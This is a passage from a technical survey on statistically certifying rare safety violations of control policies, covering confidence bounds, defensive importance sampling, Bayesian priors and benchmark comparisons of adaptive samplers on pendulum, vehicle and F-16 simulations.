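The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, also called binomial tail inversion, is the largest violation probability at which seeing k or fewer violations in N rollouts still has probability at least β. It falls below the true probability μ only if the observed count is so low that a count that low or lower had probability less than β. This happens at most a fraction β of the time, for every N and every μ. With k = 0 and 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. Showing at 95% confidence that μ is below 10⁻⁶ takes 3.0 million rollouts if none contains a violation, 4.7 million if one does and 10.5 million if five do. The tester must fix N in advance, because the guarantee no longer holds if they keep adding rollouts until the limit is low enough.

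### Why the usual error bar is no guarantee

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. This interval can fail even for plain counting, since it runs from zero to zero when the sample has no violations.

With importance weights, the interval can miss the true value μ almost every time. The reported relative error never exceeds 100%, so the interval's upper end is at most 2.96 times the estimate, and the interval misses μ whenever the estimate is below about a third of μ. For the 100 pushes with a limit at 40 and a shift of 1.0, this happens in about 99% of experiments with 10,000 rollouts.

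*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* proves a result about importance sampling that misses a failure mode. A single normally distributed disturbance causes a violation when it is above γ or below −kγ, with k less than 3, and the proposal distribution is centred on γ. As γ grows, the estimate approaches the probability of a violation above γ alone. The true squared relative error per rollout grows exponentially with γ, but the estimate of that error calculated from the sample grows only in proportion to γ.

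The proposal can miss the more likely side. If the sum of the 100 pushes has limits at 40 and −30 and the proposal shifts each push up by 0.4, 10,000 rollouts give an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error bar of 2%. The true rate is 1.4 × 10⁻³, about 44 times as high.

### Keeping a share of nominal rollouts

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed always drawing a share α of the rollouts from the nominal distribution:

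$$q_\alpha(\tau)=\alpha\,p(\tau)+(1-\alpha)\,q(\tau),\qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q_\alpha(\tau)}\le\frac1\alpha$$

As with the earlier equal mixtures, the cap also limits the mean square of a rollout's contribution, here to μ/α. The relative error is therefore at most 1/√(αμN), which is roughly the relative error of plain Monte Carlo with αN rollouts.

In the example with limits at 40 and −30, about 1,000 of the 10,000 rollouts are nominal when α = 0.1. There is a 74% chance that at least one of these ends below −30. Such a rollout would have a weight close to 10 and add about 10⁻³ to the estimate, so the tester could hardly overlook it.

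This protection requires few extra rollouts when the proposal is good. With only the upper limit at 40, a shift of 0.4 and α = 0.1, a 10% relative error takes 512 rollouts instead of 451. With the bad shift of 1.0, the same error takes about 32 million rollouts instead of 21 billion. Hesterberg generally uses a share between 0.1 and 0.5. In a test on an event with probability 0.01, a 10% share raised the mean squared error of a good proposal by about a tenth, and a 50% share nearly doubled it.

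Mixing in nominal sampling increases the number of rollouts needed by the largest factor when the proposal is excellent. The zero-variance proposal needs one rollout, but mixing in 10% nominal sampling raises that to 11 for a 10% error. Owen and Zhou found a remedy in 2000, and *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) develops it further. The remedy uses control variates, which are quantities whose averages the tester already knows. The control variates here are the ratios q/q_α and p/q_α, which both average 1 under the mixture. If their sample averages differ from 1, the sample contains too many rollouts of some kind, and a regression corrects the estimate. With the best regression coefficients, the variance is no larger than it would be using only the rollouts from the better of the two distributions, so it is zero again for the zero-variance proposal.

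Many proposals are fitted to samples. For these, *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives a bound whose two main parts are α/(1 − α) and the learning error divided by α, where α is the defensive share. A larger share therefore protects against a badly learned proposal but wastes rollouts if the proposal is good. As *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out, the method becomes plain Monte Carlo as α approaches 1.

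Certifying a 10⁻⁶ event can still take many rollouts with a defensive mixture. If a failure mode has probability 10⁻⁶ and the proposal never reaches it, a mixture with weight α = 0.1 on the nominal distribution produces it once in ten million rollouts on average. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes about 30 million rollouts, ten times as many as plain counting.

### A concentration bound for weighted rollouts

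The cap on the weights does allow a bound with a stated error level. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) start with a set of initial states from which a simplified model predicts that a controller will meet its specification. They want to bound the probability that the controller fails in a more realistic simulator when started from a state drawn from this set.

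Their algorithm first tries out start states, concentrating on those near the suspected boundary between success and failure, and fits a statistical classifier to the results. It then encloses the predicted failures in a flat-sided region, and the proposal mixes uniform sampling from that region with the nominal distribution. Let Z̄ and V̂ be the sample mean and variance of the weighted outcomes, which are w for a failure and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − β,

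$$\mu\ \le\ \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3\,\alpha\,(N-1)}$$

This is an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds a mean using the sample variance. The last term allows for large weights that have not appeared yet. The bound requires independent rollouts, probability densities that the tester can compute for both distributions, and a nominal distribution confined to the candidate set. It holds for a failure region of any shape, so a poor classifier loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

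Dietrich and her co-authors compared their bound with the Clopper–Pearson limit. In a braking test with a true failure probability of 0.00845, the gap between their bound and the truth shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for counting. The faster rate cannot continue indefinitely, because the nominal share keeps the variance above zero. In a simulated quadrotor test with a true failure probability of about 0.0137, their method gave a bound of 0.0138 from a million rollouts with β = 10⁻⁶, while counting gave 0.0143. Based on these rounded figures, counting would have needed about 30 million rollouts to get as close, though this comparison leaves out the runs used to train the classifier.

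Those failures happen about once in a hundred runs. For rare events, the last term is the largest part of the bound. At β = 0.05 it is about 8.6/(αN), so even with zero variance and α = 0.5, reducing the bound to 10⁻⁶ takes 17 million rollouts.

The example of 100 pushes with a limit at 40 shows how loose the bound can be. With a shift of 0.4 and α = 0.1, 10,000 rollouts estimate μ to within about 2%, but the guaranteed upper bound is 0.0086, roughly 270 times μ. Lowering the bound to twice μ takes 2.7 million rollouts, while Clopper–Pearson typically takes about 190,000. The inequality allows for weights up to 10, although no violating rollout in this example can have a weight above 0.0004. A tester who knew this could replace the cap of 10 with 0.0004 and get a bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ from the same rollouts, 7% above μ.

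A sharper inequality would still require such knowledge. The possible rollouts can be divided into a million sets, each with nominal probability 10⁻⁶. The proposal's probabilities for these sets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 10⁻⁶ or less. If the violations are exactly that set, any sample of fewer than three million rollouts from the proposal has more than a 5% chance of missing them all. So a tester using a fixed proposal cannot reliably certify a rate below 10⁻⁶ with fewer rollouts than counting needs, unless the tester assumes something about where violations lie or how likely they are.

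### Covering the dangerous region from outside

The Deep-PrAE method, described in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* and its longer successor, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling*, makes an assumption about where violations lie. It is the orthogonal monotonicity mentioned earlier, under which increasing any disturbance never turns a violation into a safe run. One safe rollout then proves that a whole box is safe, namely every rollout in which no disturbance is larger. The method has five steps:

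1. Sample disturbances by any method, such as cross-entropy, and run the simulator to label each sample safe or violating.
2. Join the boxes below all the safe samples. Everything outside them is an outer cover, which must contain every violation.
3. Train a neural network to separate the two labels, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes.
4. Use exact optimisation to find the most probable points of the network's cover, and centre one component of a mixture proposal on each.
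5. Sample from the mixture and estimate the nominal probability of the cover.

Step 5 needs no further simulation, because the network classifies each sample as inside or outside the cover. For example, suppose a violation occurs when a single standard normal disturbance exceeds 4. If the largest safe sample is 3.8, the cover starts at 3.8 and its probability is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 2.3 times μ. More safe samples near 4 would tighten the bound.

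The guarantee keeps the probability that the estimate falls more than a chosen percentage below μ at or below a chosen level, with a sample size that grows only polynomially in log(1/μ). Unlike Clopper–Pearson, it gives only this growth rate, not a specific number of rollouts. It also requires the disturbances to have a known, light-tailed distribution, such as a normal distribution.

The shape condition is harder to meet, because a policy that corrects its own errors can easily violate it. For example, if the pendulum is falling to the left, a harder push to the right can stop the fall.

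The longer paper tests the method on four problems. In a two-dimensional example with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴, cross-entropy with a single Gaussian gave about half the true value, usually with a reported error below 5%, and adaptive splitting was 30–40% too low. The true value lay between Deep-PrAE's lower and upper bounds. In the second problem, a violation is any point outside a five-dimensional ball, so there are infinitely many most probable points. Cross-entropy still underestimated the probability with up to 75 Gaussians, while Deep-PrAE's upper bounds held. For a ten-step random walk, its bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

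In the fourth problem, a simulated car follows another whose driver changes acceleration at random 15 times. The paper reports that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. The guarantee depends on monotonicity, and the only support for that is a set of two-dimensional slices that look monotone. The true crash rate is unknown, so the result can't be checked against it.

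The bound loosens quickly as the number of disturbances grows. With 100 independent disturbances, the chance that one random sample lies inside the box below another is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so boxes around safe samples can be used to prove very little. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect and tried two remedies. The first repeats the learning in batches, taking new samples near the current cover's most probable points. The second, Deep IS, uses the learned region only to choose the proposal and counts real violations, which gives a better estimate but no guaranteed upper bound.

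In a test where one car cuts in ahead of a self-driving car and another tailgates it, a million plain rollouts gave a crash rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That estimate is uncertain by more than 20% because it is based on only about 20 crashes. The original bound was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the batch version gave 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, and Deep IS gave a value close to the plain rollout estimate.

In the second test, Arief and colleagues added noise to every pixel of traffic-sign images and estimated how often a classifier misread them. The two bounds were about 14 and 10 times the estimated rate. Deep IS needed 419,000 samples for a 10% error, and they calculated that plain Monte Carlo would need about 43 times as many. They stopped searching for most probable points after 72 hours, when they had found 100, although many more remained. The proposal therefore no longer met the conditions of the theory, and nothing suggests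 that misread images form a monotone set.

### Adding prior evidence

A tester can also use evidence from outside the rollouts, such as design analysis or experience with earlier versions. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test record, but it requires a complete prior distribution for μ, which few people could justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when failures are few or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of that prior.

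In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only partial prior knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that μ is at most g, and wants to show that μ is at most m, where m is larger than g. After n rollouts without a violation, the least favourable prior puts θ exactly at g and the rest just above m. The confidence in the claim is then

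$$P(\mu\le m\mid n\text{ clean rollouts})=\frac{\theta\,e^{-ng}}{\theta\,e^{-ng}+(1-\theta)\,e^{-nm}}$$

With g = 10⁻⁷ and m = 10⁻⁶, reaching 95% confidence takes the following numbers of clean rollouts:

| Prior confidence that μ ≤ 10⁻⁷ | Clean rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 3.0 million rollouts and uses no prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the amount of testing to a feasible level.

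Most of the conclusion then comes from the prior. A policy that violates the limit in one in a million rollouts on average has a 44% chance of completing 830,000 rollouts without a violation, so that result alone is weak evidence. If the 90% came from a simulation study that overlooked a failure mode, the test would probably not reveal that failure mode.

The form of the prior matters as well as its strength. If the assessor is 90% confident only that μ is at most 10⁻⁶, which is the claim to be shown, no number of clean rollouts raises the guaranteed confidence above 90%. The least favourable prior then places all its probability at or just above 10⁻⁶, and testing cannot distinguish rates that close together. After a violation, the assessor also needs a lower limit on μ. Otherwise the least favourable prior places the 90% probability on a rate of exactly zero, which a single violation rules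 out, and the guaranteed confidence drops to zero.

These formulas assume that runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one failed. The assessor must then also state a prior confidence that successive runs are positively or negatively dependent.

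Recent work applies the method to vehicles already in operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys vehicles in stages and uses the failure-free operation so far to bound the risk over a limited future period. For software that changes between stages, it cites methods that carry over evidence from the old version. Some of these methods assume the update was an improvement.

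## Controlled experiments on small control systems with a known violation rate

Few of these guarantees apply when a neural network learns the proposal during the run, so researchers test such methods by experiment. They pick a system fast enough to simulate millions of times and measure the violation rate μ by plain Monte Carlo. Then they run each method several times, using far fewer simulations per run and new random numbers each time, and compare the estimates with the reference rate.

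Two scores summarise the comparison, both as fractions of μ. The signed error is (μ̂ − μ)/μ, and its average over the trials estimates the bias. The absolute error is |μ̂ − μ|/μ. A method that always estimated zero would have an absolute error of 1, so a score near 1 means that a method is about as inaccurate as that.

### PG-AIS and VB-AIS on the pendulum

Corso and colleagues used their pendulum to test two ways of training a state-dependent proposal. The first is policy gradient adaptive importance sampling, or PG-AIS:

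1. Run 200 rollouts, drawing each push from the current proposal q(a | s), a small neural network that reads the pendulum's state.
2. Rank the rollouts by severity and set a temporary threshold that a fixed share of them pass, as in the cross-entropy method.
3. Compute each rollout's importance weight and store it with the severity score.
4. Adjust the network by gradient descent so that the pushes in the passing rollouts become more probable. Each rollout counts in proportion to its weight.
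5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then estimate μ from all the stored rollouts.

A budget of 50,000 rollouts allows 250 updates. Each rollout's weight is computed from the proposal that produced it, so the estimate stays unbiased as the proposal changes. Early rollouts can still add a lot of noise because the proposal starts close to the nominal distribution. A fall at that stage has a weight near 1, so it adds about 1/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, to the estimate, which is about as large as μ itself.

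The second method, value-based adaptive importance sampling (VB-AIS), learns Q(s, a), the probability of a violation after push a in state s. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q towards a target, which is 1 if the rollout has just ended in a violation, 0 if it has ended safely, and otherwise the average of Q over the nominal pushes in the next state. VB-AIS then puts these estimates into the earlier formula for the ideal proposal. It can compute the result directly when there are five possible pushes, but when pushes are continuous, it trains a Gaussian proposal to approximate the formula's result.

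The test had two versions of the pendulum. In one, the pushes take the five values described in the first section, and μ = 2.53 × 10⁻⁵. In the other, they follow a normal distribution, and μ = 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 rollouts and used one, two or four proposals. For comparison, Corso and his co-authors included a cross-entropy method whose proposals ignore the pendulum's state. The average absolute errors were:

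| Method | Discrete pushes: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 | Continuous pushes: 1 proposal | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.99 | | | 1.03 | | |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| PG-AIS | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| VB-AIS | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Plain Monte Carlo did about as well as always reporting zero. For the discrete pendulum, the published averages and spreads match seven trials with no falls and three trials with one, two and four falls respectively.

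PG-AIS with a single proposal had an average signed error of −0.51 on the continuous pendulum, and its ten trials differed by only about 0.02. In every trial it found the falls on one side and missed those on the other. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction, and the average signed error shrank to −0.04, but the spread between trials rose to 0.12. With four proposals the spread was 0.27. A tester who did not know μ and judged by the agreement between runs would have chosen the single proposal, the only one of the three whose estimate was off by about half.

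Corso and his co-authors explain that a Gaussian cannot favour strong pushes in both directions at once because it has only one peak. The network for discrete pushes gives each of the five options its own probability, and with that network a single proposal did not miss half the falls.

PG-AIS had the best result in the table with discrete pushes and four proposals. Its average signed error there was +0.11, the same as its average absolute error, so essentially no trial came out below the reference. An unbiased estimator should sometimes come out below the true value, and importance sampling more often errs low. But the reference is uncertain by about 9% and is probably somewhat too low, in which case PG-AIS was closer to the true value than its measured error implies.

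Two standard techniques for reducing variance did not help. Adding the nominal distribution to the proposals raised the error of PG-AIS from 0.10 to 0.21 with two proposals and continuous pushes. With one proposal, the error stayed at 0.50 because the estimate still missed falls to one side. Even if half the budget had gone to nominal rollouts, they would have included an average of only 0.25 falls to that side. The other technique, common in reinforcement learning, subtracts a learned prediction of the outcome from each gradient term. It raised the error from 0.10 to 0.93, perhaps because the network could not accurately learn values as small as 10⁻⁵.

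VB-AIS was less accurate than PG-AIS in every column. Corso and his co-authors suspect the cause is its replay buffer, a store of past steps that every proposal learns from. Both proposals tried to cover both directions instead of each specialising in one. They also report that both methods failed in first attempts at problems with high-dimensional disturbances, where the tester must choose many numbers at each step.

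### SPAIS on four systems

Delecki and colleagues designed state-dependent proposal adaptive importance sampling, or SPAIS, for longer rollouts and larger disturbances. PG-AIS weights each rollout in its training step by a product of ratios, so in a long problem a few rollouts can dominate the update. SPAIS instead keeps a fixed set of rollouts that resemble violations and trains on them with equal weight:

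1. Draw as many new rollouts from the current proposal as there are in the set, and store their scores and importance weights for the final estimate.
2. Give every rollout a training weight, w̃, equal to its importance weight multiplied by the smoothed violation indicator described earlier.
3. Pair each new rollout with one in the set. The new one replaces the old with probability min(1, w̃_new/w̃_old).
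4. Adjust the proposal so that the rollouts now in the set become more probable.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, estimate μ from all the stored rollouts, using the real limit and the ordinary weights.

Step 3 is a Metropolis–Hastings update, a standard rule for making a Markov chain converge to a chosen distribution. The smoothed indicator is a logistic curve of width 0.01. If the score is the pendulum's lean in radians, the indicator is 0.5 for a rollout exactly at the limit, 0.12 for one about 1.1 degrees short and 0.007 for one 2.9 degrees short. Well short of the limit, each extra 0.01 radians of lean multiplies the indicator by about 2.7, so the set of rollouts can move towards larger leans before any rollout has fallen.

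The proposal is a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from neural networks that read the current state. Delecki and his co-authors tried it on four systems:

- The pendulum with continuous pushes.
- A car approaching a crosswalk. The tester controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the pedestrian's position and speed as the car perceives them.
- An aircraft collision-avoidance system. The tester controls how fast an intruding aircraft climbs or descends.
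- A ground-avoidance autopilot for an F-16 fighter, diving at 27 degrees from 578 feet with its wings banked. The tester adds errors to six sensor readings at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers in all.

Each reference rate came from ten million rollouts, and every method again had ten trials of 50,000 rollouts. The table gives the average absolute errors. An added column gives the expected absolute error for plain Monte Carlo, calculated from the Poisson distribution of the number of violations. Comparing it with the observed error shows how far an average of ten trials can stray from its expected value.

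| System | True rate | Plain, expected | Plain, observed | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

On the F-16, SPAIS had an error of 0.09, compared with 0.74 for plain Monte Carlo and 0.94 for PG-AIS. Plain Monte Carlo's result was unlucky, but its expected error of 0.44 is still about five times that of SPAIS. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.2 million rollouts to match SPAIS, which is 24 times the budget. It would need about 27 times the budget for the crosswalk and 18 times for collision avoidance.

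For the pendulum, the saving is about 180-fold. However, the reference is uncertain by 7% because ten million rollouts produce only about 196 falls. That uncertainty alone could cause an error of 0.06, so this test can't distinguish SPAIS from a perfect estimator.

The error on the F-16 is low even though the variance of a weight can grow quickly over 200 steps. The trained proposal mainly increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the autopilot starts to pull up, so the autopilot levels the wings too late and the aircraft hits the ground. Leaving most of the 1,200 numbers close to nominal adds little variation to the weight, which is consistent with the earlier calculation on irrelevant disturbances.

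SPAIS did worst on collision avoidance, where its signed errors had a standard deviation of 0.27. In that problem, the intruder's starting position is random, and the proposal controls only the climb rate afterwards. This may be another case where randomness the tester can't control adds variance.

In the pendulum experiment, SPAIS covered falls on both sides with a single Gaussian proposal. The proposal learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leaned, so chance could decide the initial direction. A single Gaussian can therefore be flexible enough, and the way PG-AIS trained its proposal must have been part of the reason it missed falls.

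PG-AIS reached an error of 0.10 on this pendulum in its own paper, but here its error was 0.47, close to its earlier result with one proposal, so this comparison may have used only one. On collision avoidance, its average signed error was −0.91 with a spread of 0.10, so the ten runs gave fairly similar estimates, at about a tenth of the true rate. SPAIS has not yet been used as a baseline in someone else's comparison.

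### Learning the probability itself

PG-AIS and SPAIS train a proposal and then average weighted rollouts. Accelerated Policy Evaluation, or APE, which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, introduced, learns the violation probability v(s) of each state and reports its value at the start state. After every step from s to s′ under disturbance a, it updates

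$$v(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,v(s)+\alpha\,\rho\,\big[r+v(s')\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}$$

where α is a learning rate, and r is 1 if the step caused a violation and 0 otherwise. It then changes the proposal so that

$$q(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \max\left\{\delta,\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{r+v(s')}{v(s)}\right\}$$

The small constant δ keeps every disturbance possible and stops the ratio ρ from growing without bound.

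As an example of one update, suppose the three-step pendulum leans one unit to the right with two pushes remaining, and the current estimate of v is 0.15. The proposal pushes right with probability 0.4 instead of the nominal 0.1, and the pendulum falls. Then ρ = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and with α = 0.1 the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.16. The true value is 0.18. The new score for a push to the right is 0.1 × 1/0.16 = 0.625, compared with 0.556 in the ideal proposal.

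Xu and co-authors prove that, as the number of steps goes to infinity, v and q converge to the true probability and the zero-variance proposal, respectively, if a table can hold every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. After a finite run, APE's estimate depends on how far learning has progressed and, unlike an ordinary weighted average, is not unbiased.

The table version of APE did well in a small grid world where a policy trained by deep Q-learning has to reach a goal without entering lava. The failure rate was about 4 × 10⁻³. APE's estimates settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain Monte Carlo, and both methods gave estimates between 3.9 and 4.0 × 10⁻³.

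Larger problems need approximations. The scalable version represents v with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolating between observed values, and the proposal with a normalizing flow. Xu and colleagues tested it with five random seeds on two versions of a left turn across another car's path, and on a simulated lunar lander with errors in its control inputs. Both policies were hand-written. The table gives the average signed error and the spread between seeds, as percentages of the true rate:

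| Test | True rate | APE | Cross-entropy | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, common crashes | 6.34 × 10⁻² | −1% ± 99% | −100% ± 0% | +4% ± 104% |
| Intersection, rare crashes | 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ | +64% ± 169% | −100% ± 0% | −100% ± 0% |
| Lunar lander | 1.30 × 10⁻³ | −2% ± 98% | −90% ± 5% | +6% ± 32% |

The paper emphasises that APE had the smallest bias in all three tests. However, an average over five seeds with a spread near 100% is uncertain by about 44 percentage points, so biases of 1% and 2% are partly luck. The paper also states that APE had a lower variance than plain Monte Carlo on the lander, but the published figures show that APE's spread was three times as large.

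After about 1,000 episodes, three-quarters of APE's rollouts at the rare intersection ended in a crash. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of producing even one crash. APE thus finds crashes in far fewer episodes, but its estimate of μ is less impressive. Its root-mean-square error was 3.07 × 10⁻⁶, while always reporting zero gives 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. Root-mean-square error has a weakness here, because for a safety case an estimate a few times too high is much less harmful than an estimate of zero.

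The cross-entropy results are the clearest warning that a method can find many crashes and still underestimate their probability. At both intersections, this method produced a higher share of crashes than APE, but its estimate of μ was practically zero, even where one drive in sixteen ends in a crash. The five seeds agreed almost perfectly on this estimate. Xu and co-authors think the method had concentrated on a subset of the failure modes.

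### Tests on formulas instead of controllers

A tester can compute a much more accurate reference when each run only involves evaluating a formula. Helal and Elvira (2026) used ten billion samples for theirs in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, and repeated each method 100 times. Their FAMIS method passes several Gaussian distributions through one shared normalizing flow to make a mixture of proposals. A repulsion term in the training objective pushes the Gaussians apart so that they do not all concentrate on the same failure mode.

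FAMIS trains for 700 rounds and usually draws 100 samples in each, some of them from a broad distribution that may reveal new failure regions. It fits the mixture to a smoothed violation indicator that gradually sharpens and moves towards the real limit. The objective combines the forward divergence, which favours covering every mode, with the reverse divergence, which improves the fit around modes already found. The estimate uses a further 2,000 samples from the final mixture, which brings the total to 72,000 evaluations, including training.

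None of the five examples contains a controller or a sequence of steps. The first only tests whether the mixture can reproduce distributions with several peaks. The other four estimate failure probabilities using a formula that takes all the random inputs at once and returns a safety margin. This form is common in structural reliability, the study of whether random loads exceed what a structure can bear.

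In one two-dimensional example, adding proposal components reduced the error of FAMIS far more than adding samples. Failure occurs when the product of two standard normal inputs is at least 10 in absolute value, which has probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. The failure region has four parts, one in each quadrant. With two components and 100 samples per round, FAMIS had a root-mean-square relative error of 0.49, about the error expected from missing two of the four parts. Drawing 1,000 samples per round reduced the error only to 0.38, about what plain Monte Carlo would achieve with the same 702,000 evaluations. With four components and 100 samples per round, the error was 0.02.

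FAMIS also worked with many inputs. In a strongly nonlinear problem with 300 inputs and a true rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, its estimates averaged 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ with a spread of 13%. In another problem, one input controls the spread of all the others. With 51 inputs and a true rate of 1.37 × 10⁻⁵, FAMIS averaged 1.36 × 10⁻⁵. An earlier normalizing-flow method averaged 3.03 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true rate, although its 100 estimates varied by only about 3%.

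Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, provide some evidence on whether such accuracy would carry over to a controller. They run the same methods on a mechanical problem and a control problem, though they do not test FAMIS itself. The mechanical problem is an oscillating mass on a nonlinear spring, shaken by a force with 200 random inputs. The control problem is an F-16 ground-avoidance system with 202 random inputs, which describe two starting angles and drifting errors in two sensors. The F-16 fails if it hits the ground or stalls, and the total probability of failure is 6.11 × 10⁻⁴.

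Each proposal is a mixture of eight Gaussians over all the inputs at once, so it does not react to the aircraft's state during the dive. An ordinary Gaussian mixture needs a full covariance matrix for each component, about 164,000 numbers in all for the F-16. Each cross-entropy round has only about 2,000 selected rollouts from which to estimate them. The low-rank version assumes that the inputs vary together along at most eight directions per component, which cuts the number to about 13,000. Besides the cross-entropy method, Kruse and his co-authors tried a sequential method that moves samples towards failure with a Markov chain. The table gives the average signed error over 50 trials, with the standard deviation between trials:

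| Fitting method and proposal | Oscillator | F-16 | Rollouts used on F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, low-rank | 0.00 ± 0.03 | −0.49 ± 0.62 | 69,000 |
| Sequential, low-rank | 0.00 ± 0.08 | −0.64 ± 0.21 | 159,000 |
| Cross-entropy, full | −1.00 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 109,000 |
| Sequential, full | −1.00 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 0.00 | 172,000 |

The low-rank mixtures performed very well on the oscillator but poorly on the F-16. The full mixtures found stalls but no ground collisions, and their estimates were repeatedly about a thousandth of the true rate. Plain Monte Carlo would have outperformed all four methods on the F-16, since 69,000 rollouts would produce about 42 failures, for a relative error of 15%.

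The number of inputs was almost the same in both problems, so dimension alone does not explain the difference. The aircraft's controller responds to sensor readings, and the same sensor error can be harmless at one moment and fatal at another. SPAIS, which uses a proposal distribution that depends on the current state, handled a different F-16 test with six times as many inputs. But the two F-16 tests also differ in starting conditions, disturbances and failure rate, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the state-dependent proposal.

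### Reference rates, numbers of trials and hidden costs

The true rates in these control tests range from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, and those for PG-AIS and SPAIS lie near 10⁻⁵. The computing time needed to establish a reference rate largely determines this choice. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) lists the time taken for several brute-force references. Ten million rollouts of an F-16 autopilot took 4.7 days and gave a failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Two billion rollouts of a lunar lander took 520 days and gave a 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ probability of missing the pad. At that speed, observing 100 failures of a system with μ = 10⁻⁹ would take about 71 years.

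So no control test of this kind can confirm an estimate at the rates the most demanding safety cases require. A method that works at 10⁻⁵ may get worse as the event becomes rarer, and the theory of logarithmic efficiency rarely covers learned proposals. Repeating a test on the same system with a stricter and a looser limit would at least show whether the error grows or shrinks as violations become rarer. The two intersections in the study by Xu and co-authors come closest to this, with rates that differ by a factor of 37,000, but training also started from a different proposal for each intersection.

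The number of trials also limits the conclusions. Suppose a method gives a good estimate in 95% of trials and a badly wrong one in the other 5%. Ten trials would then include no badly wrong estimate 60% of the time. If none of the trials goes badly wrong, the exact form of the rule of three, applied to trials instead of rollouts, gives a 95% upper limit on the share of bad trials of 45% for five trials, 26% for ten, 5.8% for fifty and 3.0% for a hundred. Ten trials are enough to show that a method nearly always misses a failure mode, as with the single-proposal pendulum, but too few to show that SPAIS rarely misses one.

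For a comparison to be fair, the budget must also include every rollout. PG-AIS and SPAIS learn from the same 50,000 rollouts that give the estimate, and Helal and Elvira, like Kruse and his co-authors, include training in their totals. The budget usually excludes rollouts used for tuning. Helal and Elvira tuned all the methods for each example to get the best performance they observed, which a tester who did not know μ could not do. Choosing settings can take more rollouts than the budget itself. For example, running ten trials each with one, two and four proposals on the pendulum takes 1.5 million rollouts, enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate the continuous pendulum's rate with a relative error of about 18%.

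## Controlled experiments on policies trained by reinforcement learning

Training a policy by reinforcement learning can produce a log of the episodes in which earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used this log to decide which conditions to test the finished policy in. In one of their two simulated tasks, a humanoid must stand without its head dropping below 0.7 metres. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and starts from one of about 60 million standing poses. In the other, a car must drive round a track without touching a wall, and twelve numbers describe the track's shape. The tester chooses only the pose or the track, and any other variation is random.

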